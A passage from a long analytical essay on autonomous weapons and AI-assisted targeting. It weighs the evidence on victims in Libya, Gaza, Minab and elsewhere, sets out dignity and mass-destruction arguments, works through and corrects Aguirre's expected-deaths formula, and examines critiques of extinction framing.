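The term is also so broad that it covers people a weapons treaty cannot help, such as someone refused a loan by a computer. Survivors of cluster munitions told their stories in support of a campaign and gained a legal right to care, but people harmed by biased policing would be telling theirs in support of a treaty that offers them little, unless the same campaigners also fight for limits on police technology.

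### Libya, 2020

Autonomous weapons may already have direct victims. In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish support, drove back fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that drones or autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small, four-rotor Turkish drone that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can steer it, or it can use machine learning to recognise vehicles and people. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator.

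Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that, if confirmed, the Kargu-2 attack would probably be the first known use of an autonomous weapon to kill. It added that nobody knew whether any soldiers had died, though it took the panel to imply that some had. The panel's wording does not establish that a Kargu-2 struck anyone while choosing its own target, and "remotely engaged" could equally mean that a human operator controlled it. The Verge quoted a phrase about "significant casualties" as if it referred to Haftar's troops, but in the panel's text, which Rešlová also reprints, it refers to Russian-made Pantsir air-defence systems.

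Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, told The Verge that the drone could operate autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. He added that the battle also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which made it hard to attribute casualties to any one system. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the report strongly implied autonomous use, but agreed that observers could not have confirmed it: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

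A soldier who survived could describe a drone that followed him and exploded, but he might not know whether anyone was steering it. Only the operators or the drone's software records could confirm that. He would also be an awkward figure for a campaign modelled on the one against landmines, because he was a fighter and a lawful target for much of the battle.

In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021), the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argues that the search for a first robot killing misses the important legal question, which is whether the weapon can recognize people it may not attack. The law forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and retreating troops include many of both. Nasu doubts that image recognition can reliably identify a man with internal injuries. It might detect that a soldier has dropped his rifle, but miss one who wants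 to surrender and is unable to let go of his. Survivors could help establish whether such people were attacked, because a soldier knows whether he had his hands up, even if he does not know whether a person or software was flying the drone.

### Gaza

Published accounts of AI's role in Gaza concern choosing targets, not firing at them. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, summarises what Israeli officers have said. A system called the Gospel produced potential targets so fast that officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Another system, Lavender, at one stage listed 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. That figure does not show how many of them Israel attacked.

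Both systems count as targeting decision support because a person still approved each strike. One intelligence source said he spent twenty seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If this was common, the difference between these systems and an autonomous weapon was mostly formal. But this is one person's account, and officers in other units may have checked more carefully.

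In these accounts, the public's knowledge of Lavender and the Gospel comes from people who used them. A woman whose house collapsed can say who was inside, whether there was a warning and whether any fighters lived nearby, but not whether Lavender had listed her neighbour or how long an officer spent looking at his name. According to Airwars, as of March 2026 Israel had never officially acknowledged killing civilians in strikes that used AI.

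### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) counts 123 children, and a caption in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the total above 170. These victims are as identifiable as any in the landmine campaign, but the part software played in their deaths is disputed.

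American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and it suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. According to Klare, senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to an American strike based on old targeting data, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A week later, in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported, citing former officials and people familiar with the campaign, that the school stood on a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list compiled by people over decades. Analysts had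 missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. An internet search might have revealed the school. On this account, AI did not cause the error and might have caught it.

In September, by contrast, Outlook India reported that Pentagon investigators had found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and old satellite images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. O'Connor also lists ignored warnings among the reported causes, but the Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November.

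The later reports deserve somewhat more weight because they draw on an official inquiry, which could examine records that Albergotti's anonymous sources may not have seen. But the two accounts could both be true. People may have put the compound on the list and failed to update it, and the software may then have moved it through planning so quickly that nobody checked again. Albergotti writes that Maven cuts hours or days of work to minutes. In that case the software would have worked as designed, as Palantir's statement suggests, and the military would still have relied on it too much. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors.

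Parents in Minab can describe the explosion and say who died, but they cannot know which analyst overlooked a wall or what appeared on an American officer's screen, and American rules do not guarantee them an answer. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary from the think tank project Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the lack of any rule requiring the Pentagon, after grave harm to civilians, to pause, commission an independent audit or account publicly for what happened.

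### "No way of knowing"

Two earlier American strikes suggest that even the armed forces may be unable or unwilling to supply the missing information. In February 2024 US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a twenty-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar, a nurse, had to identify the remains.

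That same month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found no sign of its use, then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars had reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that, so far, they had not examined the technology used to choose targets.

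The other strike took place in Syria in 2019, near the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Barakat, a farm labourer, was travelling home with two friends when helicopters fired on their vehicle. His friends died, and he lost his right arm. He told his story to the American broadcaster NPR that year, without knowing that the strike had been AI-assisted. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) explains that the public learned this only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. An image-recognition program had spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander had then called in the attack.

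Even with better records, anyone who blames a death on autonomy or decision support must also show that the person would probably have lived if people had done the work alone. Investigators blamed human error when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and nobody can prove that human analysts would have spared the school in Minab.

Researchers can use statistics to study civilian harm without having to explain each death. Shabibi studied harm in Somalia around the time Project Maven, the Pentagon's wider AI targeting programme, arrived there in December 2017. Harm rose, and he found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI makes strikes safer, but it does not show that AI caused the increase, because the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year.

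The Convention on Cluster Munitions promises care to victims of those weapons. If a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same promise, injured people might have to prove that no human had chosen to attack them, which few could do. To be workable, the treaty would have to either presume that the weapon was autonomous unless the attacking state produced its records, or promise care to everyone injured in the conflict, regardless of the weapon.

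### An argument that needs no casualty

If victims are so hard to identify, campaigners could make their case without them, as Rosert and Sauer proposed in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a year before their comparison of the three campaigns. They objected to how much the campaign emphasized civilians and the claim that machines cannot tell them from soldiers. They accepted that claim for current and foreseeable technology. But better software could undermine it, and governments could get around it by using the weapons only where civilians are unlikely to be, such as on the high seas. The claim also implies that a machine may kill soldiers as long as it spares everyone else.

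Their alternative begins with human dignity, which forbids treating a person as an object. They cite the first article of Germany's constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. A machine does not understand what it means to take a life, so when it selects and kills someone, it treats that person as a data point. People should therefore always make the decision to kill. This conclusion does not depend on how accurate the machine is, and it would apply as fully to Haftar's retreating soldiers as to schoolchildren. It would hold even if no autonomous weapon had yet killed anyone.

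Rosert and Sauer give two replies to the objection that victims are equally dead whoever or whatever killed them. The first is that a death is arbitrary if nobody meant it, and that this wrongs the person who dies. People can be wronged without knowing it, for example when someone secretly reads their letters. Rosert and Sauer put more weight on the second reply, which is their fear that a country may stop caring about the deaths it causes if no soldier has to live with having killed. They offer little evidence for this prediction about public attitudes.

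Nasu raises a harder objection in the Lieber Institute's article. Long-range artillery already kills people the gunners never see, often many at once, and he asks why a drone that picks out only enemy soldiers should be less humane. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner at least decides when and where to fire, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon leaves those choices to the machine. But a commander who releases drones over a trench full of enemy soldiers has also decided that those soldiers may die. So the disagreement is about how specific a human decision must be.

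The Israeli officer with his twenty seconds raises the same question. A person approved every target on his list, so the process would formally satisfy a rule that people must make the decision. If dignity requires more, lawyers have to specify how much time and information the person needs. In their 2020 comparison, Rosert and Sauer recommended that states write a duty of human control into law instead of banning a category of weapons. Such a duty is better suited than a ban to regulating a function, but it still needs a standard for what counts as control.

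The dignity argument may appeal to the public. Rosert and Sauer cite surveys in which 55 per cent of Americans and 71 per cent of Germans opposed autonomous weapons or handing control of weapons to AI, and they think most people react by instinct rather than on legal grounds. But the argument gives survivors no particular part in the campaign, because scholars and lawyers can make it on their own and nobody can testify to an affront to dignity that has not yet happened. It also gives no reason to pay for surgery or pensions, since a state could violate a rule based on dignity without injuring anyone.

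AI-assisted strikes have witnesses, even if they cannot testify about the software, and some of what they want has little to do with who or what chose the target. Anmar al-Rawi told Airwars that his family had received no compensation, and that "there has to be some sort of recognition and apology". The letter of condolence did not explain how his brother had died. A duty to record which targets software proposed, and to tell bereaved families, would partly address his complaint, but the principle that only people should decide to kill does not imply such a duty.

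## How did mass destruction and existential risk enter the case against autonomous weapons?

Campaigners first opposed autonomous weapons because they might kill civilians by mistake. From 2015, AI researchers also warned that someone might use the weapons to kill very large numbers of people on purpose. People who study threats to human survival later added that the weapons might help start a nuclear war. All three arguments can be made before anyone has died, but they support different treaties.

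### The child with the toy gun

*Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, recounts how the case against these weapons changed. Russell had worked for more than a decade on ways to verify the ban on nuclear tests, and sat on a local committee of Human Rights Watch. In February 2013 the organisation emailed him to ask him to support a new campaign. It said that a killer robot might accidentally target children playing with toy guns, and argued that robots lack the compassion that can hold a soldier back. Russell suggested starting with a professional code under which computer scientists would refuse to design algorithms that can decide to kill people.

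The child was imaginary, but the example encouraged readers to picture one person's death, much as a survivor's testimony does. It also illustrated the legal objection that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters.

Humanitarian organisations framed the issue before the UN took it up, according to the chronology in Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014). Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, their first report on the subject, in November 2012. The campaign began in April 2013, and the UN expert Christof Heyns submitted his report that May. This order makes it doubtful that the example grew out of a UN report of 2013, as Russell recalls.

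Like Rosert and Sauer, Russell later objected to the emphasis on accidental targeting, which he called "a strategic mistake". American and British diplomats in Geneva answered concerns about accidental targeting by arguing that automated targeting could protect civilians. That reply assumes that armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths in each attack but armies and armed groups attack ten times as often, five times as many civilians will die.

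Rosert and Sauer turned to human dignity, but Russell did not. He had met officers who took their responsibility for life and death very seriously, but he doubted that morality and honour would sway governments that don't trust each other to be moral or honourable.

### An appeal to self-interest

In 2015 the CCW invited Russell to Geneva as an expert. He compared an autonomous weapon to a chess program, whose designers write the rules but do not choose the moves. He told diplomats that the necessary parts already existed. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners expected such weapons in 20 to 30 years, while Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". A self-driving car has to be almost perfect, but a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough because an army can send three, and if their failures are independent, all three will fail less than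 1 per cent of the time.

Russell then described a possible future weapon, a flying robot smaller than a tin of shoe polish that could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and one person could launch them all at once, whereas a million rifles need a million soldiers. Russell called them "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". An attacker could program them to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group, and leave the buildings intact. The attacker could also move gradually from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line like the first use of a nuclear weapon.

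He meant this as an appeal to national self-interest, because powerful states would lose their advantage if anyone could buy such weapons. He used biological weapons as a precedent. American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become a cheap means of mass extermination, and President Nixon gave them up in 1969 after concluding that they would make the United States less secure. The reasoning resembles Cold War arms control more than humanitarian disarmament, because the alarm is about the people in the targeted city but survivors have no part in writing the rules.

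The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the presentation. The Americans and British did not, and Russell suspects they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy developing the same weapons. More than ten years later, the appeal still has not persuaded the states whose support matters most. The United States, Russia and Israel were resisting legally binding controls in November 2026, according to NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The humanitarian appeal has not persuaded them either. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) repeated it that month, warning that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

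Fear of mass destruction also supports a narrower treaty. In late 2019, Max Tegmark hosted supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons at his house in Boston, where they considered banning only weapons below a certain weight and explosive charge. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding ordnance lighter than 400 grams. Such a rule could prevent swarms of small killing machines while letting major powers keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought it better than nothing but far from ideal, because states would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. The rule also would not protect civilians from larger autonomous weapons such as tanks.

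Campaigners themselves combined humanitarian arguments with warnings of mass destruction. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay written from within the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, appeared in August 2015, a week after AI researchers released an open letter that broadened support for a ban. It begins with the dead of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, then argues that autonomous weapons would have difficulty telling civilians from combatants, leave no one to hold responsible, and risk an arms race. It ends by quoting the 1955 letter in which Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned that nuclear weapons might destroy humanity. Campaigners thus borrowed the language of human survival from the nuclear debate, although the harm they predicted from autonomous weapons was mass destruction rather than extinction.

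### *Slaughterbots*

In 2017 Stuart Russell and others made the short film *Slaughterbots* with the effects company Space Digital and money from the Future of Life Institute. Terminator pictures in the press had encouraged the idea that the danger was a machine that hated humanity, and the film was meant to counter that idea. In one storyline, the head of an arms company shows an audience a tiny quadcopter that can find and kill a chosen person. In the other, unknown attackers use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and students at universities in several countries.

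The film opened at the CCW in November 2017 and soon had millions of views. News organisations gradually began to use its images instead of the Terminator's. Many of Russell's colleagues believed the film's sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why delegates were discussing science fiction and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away, though a Turkish company had unveiled the Kargu drone earlier that year.

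*Slaughterbots* gives the mass-destruction argument individual victims, whom it otherwise lacks, and shows them being hunted. But the film-makers chose legislators and students as the victims to make the threat feel close to an audience that included diplomats from powerful states. Nobody who had lived under real drones appears as a witness.

Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, answered the film with an article titled "Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'". Tegmark, Russell and two colleagues replied that states had reasons to build large drone armies, that defence would be difficult and that terrorists could obtain the weapons. Turchin (2018), in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, describes a different objection from some people in the AI safety community, who thought that autonomous weapons could never threaten human survival and therefore distracted from superintelligence,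 meaning AI far more capable than any person. Critics of extinction warnings argue the reverse, that worrying about superintelligence distracts from more immediate harms.

### How far mass destruction is from extinction

An attack that killed a million people would be an immense crime, but about one person in 8,000 would die. Turchin estimated that killing everyone would take 300 billion dollars' worth of drones, before any spending on weapons or delivery. He assumed ten billion people, one drone for each, and the 2018 price of 30 dollars for a small drone with a camera. Such drones have about ten minutes of battery life, so something would have to carry them to within a kilometre or two of every person.

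Turchin concluded that drones could cause extinction only under unusual conditions. The drones would have to cost perhaps less than a dollar each and fly much farther, defences would have to lag behind, and governments would have to build swarms to kill civilians. More advanced AI would also have to arrive late, or it would become the greater danger. He put the chance of extinction by this route at about 1 per cent, a personal judgement that does not follow from the cost estimate. He thought it much more likely that drones would contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

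### Three reasons to care

The Future of Life Institute worried that people concerned with existential risk were neglecting autonomous weapons. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, addressed them in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He published the essay in November 2020 on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good, and on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss risks from AI.

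Aguirre's first reason was that limiting autonomous weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Rival powers may race to build either technology, keep their work secret and lose control of the result. Autonomous weapons are unpopular and few companies yet depend on them, so he considered them the easiest subject for military powers to learn to cooperate on.

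Readers on LessWrong doubted that the lesson would apply to AGI. One saw at least a 30 per cent chance that the first powerful AGI would come from work on science or commercial services, where a weapons treaty would be of little use. The same reader feared that a failed or empty agreement would use up governments' goodwill, and that someone could satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule by pressing "confirm" without understanding the decision. Aguirre replied that agreements tend to make further agreements easier, and cited the treaties on biological weapons and outer space. On the effective altruism forum, a critic asked what anyone had learned from the landmine ban that would help with AGI. A defender of the essay called landmines the wrong analogy and preferred the Biological Weapons Convention to the landmine treaty, which survivors had done so much to shape.

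Aguirre's second reason is that some autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction, which he defines as weapons that let one person kill many people without an army or similar organisation. A swarm of small armed drones would qualify, but guns and tanks do not, because killing more people with them takes more soldiers.

The third reason is that autonomous weapons make war between great powers more likely. A government may attack more readily if it risks no soldiers and can hide its role. Once fighting starts, commanders want their own machines to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit a predictable machine. Each side therefore has a motive to make its weapons faster and less predictable, to the point where they react to one another before anyone can intervene. Aguirre considered this the most worrying danger because such a clash might lead to nuclear war.

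### Four hundred dollars per death

Aguirre estimated the cost of a drone swarm to show that it could compete with a nuclear bomb. He supposed that a factory could make armed microdrones for 100 dollars each. If half of them fail, each death takes two drones and costs 200 dollars. He doubled that to 400 dollars to cover delivery, so 100,000 deaths would cost 40 million dollars. By his account, a nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a 100-kiloton bomb on the centre of San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. At 80 million dollars, such a warhead would also cost 400 dollars per death.

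The result depends heavily on guesses. If only one drone in ten succeeded, the same method would give a cost of 2,000 dollars per death. The critic on the forum pointed out that microdrones in this price range fly only about 100 metres, that most people in a city are indoors at any moment, and that the noise of the first explosions would warn the rest. Aguirre's side answered that the critic was assuming little progress in the weapons and costly protection everywhere else. Nobody had yet built the 100-dollar weapon, though the drones could improve.

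### Soldiers saved and a nuclear war risked

The best humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons is that machines could die in place of soldiers. Aguirre weighed this against the danger of nuclear war. Let *N* be the number of soldiers who would die in an ordinary war, *M* the number of people who would die in a nuclear war, and *Pn* the probability that the ordinary war leads to a nuclear one when people do the fighting. Expected deaths, meaning the possible deaths weighted by their probability, are then

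*N* + *PnM*.

If machines replace the soldiers, those *N* deaths disappear, but the probability of nuclear war changes to *Py*. Expected deaths become

*PyM*.

Subtracting the first total from the second gives the number of extra deaths that the weapons cause:

(*Py* − *Pn*)*M* − *N*.

Aguirre's essay mistakenly gives the difference as (*Py* − *Pn*)(*M* − *N*). If the weapons had no effect on the chance of nuclear war, *Py* would equal *Pn* and this expression would equal zero, even though the weapons would save *N* soldiers. The correct expression would equal −*N*.

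The weapons cause more deaths than they prevent when *Py* − *Pn* is greater than *N* divided by *M*. Suppose that 50,000 soldiers would die in the ordinary war and a billion people in the nuclear one. The threshold is 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points, so a rise in the chance of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 1.005 per cent would cancel the benefit. A rise of 0.001 percentage points would leave a net saving of 40,000 lives, whereas Aguirre's expression would give a loss of about 10,000. His broader conclusion still holds after this correction because the threshold is so low.

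But nobody can measure the chance of nuclear war that finely. The estimates Aguirre cites for the next few decades run from about 0.5 to 20 per cent, so the important question is whether autonomous weapons raise or lower the probability. The critic argued that an incident is less likely to escalate if few people die at the start, and doubted that more precise weapons make governments much keener on war. By contrast, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers makes offensive war politically easier. Both effects could be real. If the number of clashes doubled while the chance of each one turning nuclear fell by a third, the total danger would still rise by a third.

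### The people missing from the sum

Aguirre's second total includes only deaths in a nuclear war, because he imagines machines replacing the soldiers in the ordinary war. It has no term for people whom the autonomous weapons kill. Yet if only one side has the weapons, the other side's soldiers still die, and so may civilians.

If *A* is the number of people the weapons kill, the difference becomes

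(*Py* − *Pn*)*M* + *A* − *N*.

If *A* is 20,000 and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls from 0.005 to 0.003 percentage points. If *A* is larger than *N*, the weapons lead to more deaths even if they have no effect on nuclear risk.

In Aguirre's defence, he was answering people who favour autonomous weapons because they would save soldiers' lives. He accepted that the weapons would save all those lives, counted no deaths caused directly by the weapons, and still concluded against them. Including the weapons' victims would normally strengthen his case. A complete account would also count civilians killed by human soldiers, whom he leaves out of the first total. If the weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, that would count in their favour, but the reduction would have to be very large to outweigh even a small rise in the danger of nuclear war.

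For the same reason, the victims hardly affect the result. Twenty thousand deaths move the threshold by 0.002 percentage points, and some people object on moral grounds to any method that gives victims so little weight.

Such victims now appear to exist. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, and that weapons of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. A Ukrainian drone maker said AI had identified the targets near Bakhmut. The total toll is much less certain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes a remark that "AI-enhanced drone warfare" has caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war. That range is too wide to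 put into a formula, and the quoted phrase also covers drones that people steer.

### Doubts about a global catastrophe

Many scholars of catastrophic risk were not convinced that swarms posed a risk on that scale. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) set the threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions within a few years. Although that is far below extinction, they judged that autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach it in the near term.

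They compared Aguirre's 40 million dollars with the prices of nuclear weapons. An American B61 bomb cost 4.9 million dollars, without the aircraft, and a North Korean warhead cost 18 to 53 million. Swarms looked somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, although they need no uranium or plutonium and might be easier to obtain. A state that already had nuclear weapons would gain little by building swarms for the same purpose.

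They also doubted that anyone could make enough drones. A 2019 forecast put worldwide military purchases of attack drones at about 2,000 over the following decade. Consumers bought around five million drones in 2020, so Maas and colleagues accepted that civilian factories could close the gap if governments converted them all. Their doubt about production is now the weakest part of their case, because the forecast predates the war in Ukraine, where both armies have turned cheap small drones into weapons. Their other doubts have held up better. The smallest drones have little range or explosive power, and an attacker would still have to deliver them to several regions. Maas and colleagues leave open whether a government could use autonomous weapons for genocide or mass repression at home, which they consider a neglected danger.

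Maas and colleagues found a much greater risk of global catastrophe from the use of AI in, around or against nuclear forces, and they outline six ways it could make escalation more likely. This supports Aguirre's third reason better than his second. But much of the danger lies in software that warns of attacks or advises commanders, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover. Ruhl (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, complains that the focus on humanitarian concerns and a formal ban neglects these strategic threats.

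A more recent paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), takes swarms more seriously. It considers what might happen if AI greatly sped up technological progress, and calculates that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar, so someone could build them quickly and in secret. At the assumed volume of 16 cubic centimetres each, eight billion drones would take up about 128,000 cubic metres, equal to a hall 80 metres square and 20 metres high. This would answer the doubt about supply if automated factories could produce that many, but the drones would still have to reach eight billion people.

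*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead focuses on war, arguing that governments' greater willingness to start conflicts, combined with automated nuclear escalation, could threaten humanity's long-term future. It relies on Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who present autonomous weapons as a nearer danger than superintelligence because the danger depends on fewer assumptions about future technology. Neither of the 2025 works shows that today's drones could kill a million people across several regions, so they weaken the earlier doubt mainly for a future with much more capable AI.

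Leaders of AI companies now describe the danger on the same scale. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" directed by powerful AI (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to The Decoder, he thinks fully autonomous weapons also have legitimate uses in defending democracies. He did not conclude that states should ban them. A government that accepts his warning could take it as a reason to build its own swarm first.

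## Does speaking of human extinction erase people who are already targeted?

Aguirre's comparison of war deaths did not include the people whom autonomous weapons kill. Critics of extinction framing consider such omissions typical. They say that warnings of extinction leave out people whom AI already harms, let billions of possible deaths outweigh the harm to those people, blame "AI" for what governments and companies choose to do, and have wealthy experts speak in place of the people affected.

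One of these complaints can apply to a warning even if the others do not. For example, a philosopher who argues that preventing extinction matters more than banning drones is giving the victims of drone strikes lower priority, but has not forgotten them.

### Victims left out

Of the versions of this charge that deal with weapons, the fullest is *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, by two doctoral researchers, Singh and Vale. It is an entry in the "AI Lexicon" of the AI Now Institute, a US research group. Singh and Vale describe three dangers that AI already poses to people in the Global South: autonomous weapons, job losses from automation, and damage from mining and electronic waste. They argue that these dangers equal the imagined ones in "magnitude and moral significance", yet books about existential risk concentrate on superintelligence.

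Their evidence about weapons is weaker than their moral point. They write that autonomous weapons have killed civilians in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa since at least 2012, but the 2012 study they cite is about the civilian impact of remotely piloted drones. They also cite the UN panel's report on Libya, which did not establish that a drone had selected its own target and hit someone. A book on existential risk may well leave out the victims of drones, but most of them were not victims of autonomous weapons.

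The best-known version of the complaint concerns AI in general. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied three days later. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also pointed to a footnote that included eugenics among "potentially catastrophic" things, although eugenics has had victims since the nineteenth century.

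The footnote is a good example of erasure because it treats a harm with known victims as only a possibility. The rest of the list is less convincing. By the critics' own account, the letter recommended watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic media, so it did not ignore that subject. Their own reply does not mention weapons, although the UN panel's report on Libya was two years old by then, and this does not show that they were indifferent to people who die in air strikes. A short text about one danger always leaves out others, so an omission alone is weak evidence of disregard.

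Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who studies racial and gender bias in facial recognition, warns everyone without leaving out the people already harmed. She calls people whom AI systems harm "the excoded". In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), she names Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, three men whom police falsely arrested because of AI, and two sentences later tells her readers, "We can all be excoded." When Strickland asked her about the existential risk from superintelligence in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, she answered that the "x-risk" that concerned her was being excoded. She mentioned lethal autonomous weapons, and also systems that "kill people slowly" by keeping them from health care, housing and work.

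Defenders of extinction warnings reply that people whom armies now target are part of humanity and would die with everyone else. That is true, but extinction is only part of the danger they face. Suppose that everyone on Earth has a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe over the coming decades, and that people in one war zone have a further 2 per cent chance of dying in an AI-assisted strike. A policy that halves the risk of catastrophe halves the danger to someone in a peaceful city, but lowers the danger to someone in the war zone only from about 3 per cent to 2.5. Each person's risk falls by half a percentage point, but the warning describes only the danger that the person in the war zone shares with everyone else.

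How much an omission matters therefore depends on what a text is for. A sentence that calls extinction "a global priority" leaves room for other priorities, but whatever is left off the agenda of a summit or research fund gets no time or money. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, makes a moderate version of the complaint on this basis in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as "the sole focus".

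### Victims outweighed

Émile Torres objects to how some writers on existential risk weigh present victims. Torres criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among our most important moral duties, after defending the general idea in an earlier book. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that climate change is "not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario". Tallinn may be right on the usual definition, since climate change could kill millions of people without ending the species or ruining its future. Torres worries about what happens to those millions if only existential risks count.

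The worry comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Counting a trillion descendants who would otherwise be born, it saves about a million, far more than any AI-assisted air campaign has killed. In the same essay, Torres writes that longtermists turn morality into "an abstract numbers game", trivialise past atrocities and give themselves a "moral excuse" to minimise future ones. *Against longtermism*, a later essay by Torres in the magazine Aeon, calls the view quite possibly "the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

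Torres draws mainly on longtermists' writings to warn about where their reasoning could lead, and is not writing about weapons. *Remarks about longtermism*, a reply on the effective altruism forum, objects that much of the criticism is really aimed at a technological utopianism that some early longtermists favoured. People can care about the far future without wanting to fill space with digital minds. They also don't have to be longtermists to fear extinction, because the deaths of eight billion living people would be reason enough.

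But the problem remains even when the calculation leaves out future people. Even 8,000 expected lives outweigh a family in a bombed house, so the complaint applies to any method that adds up lives. Humanitarian organisations also add up lives when they decide which minefield to clear first. The better objection is to using the total to excuse a killing. A government that kills a family unlawfully owes the survivors an explanation and compensation, however many other people its weapons programme may protect. Someone can consistently use expected deaths to divide a research budget and refuse to use them to justify an air strike.

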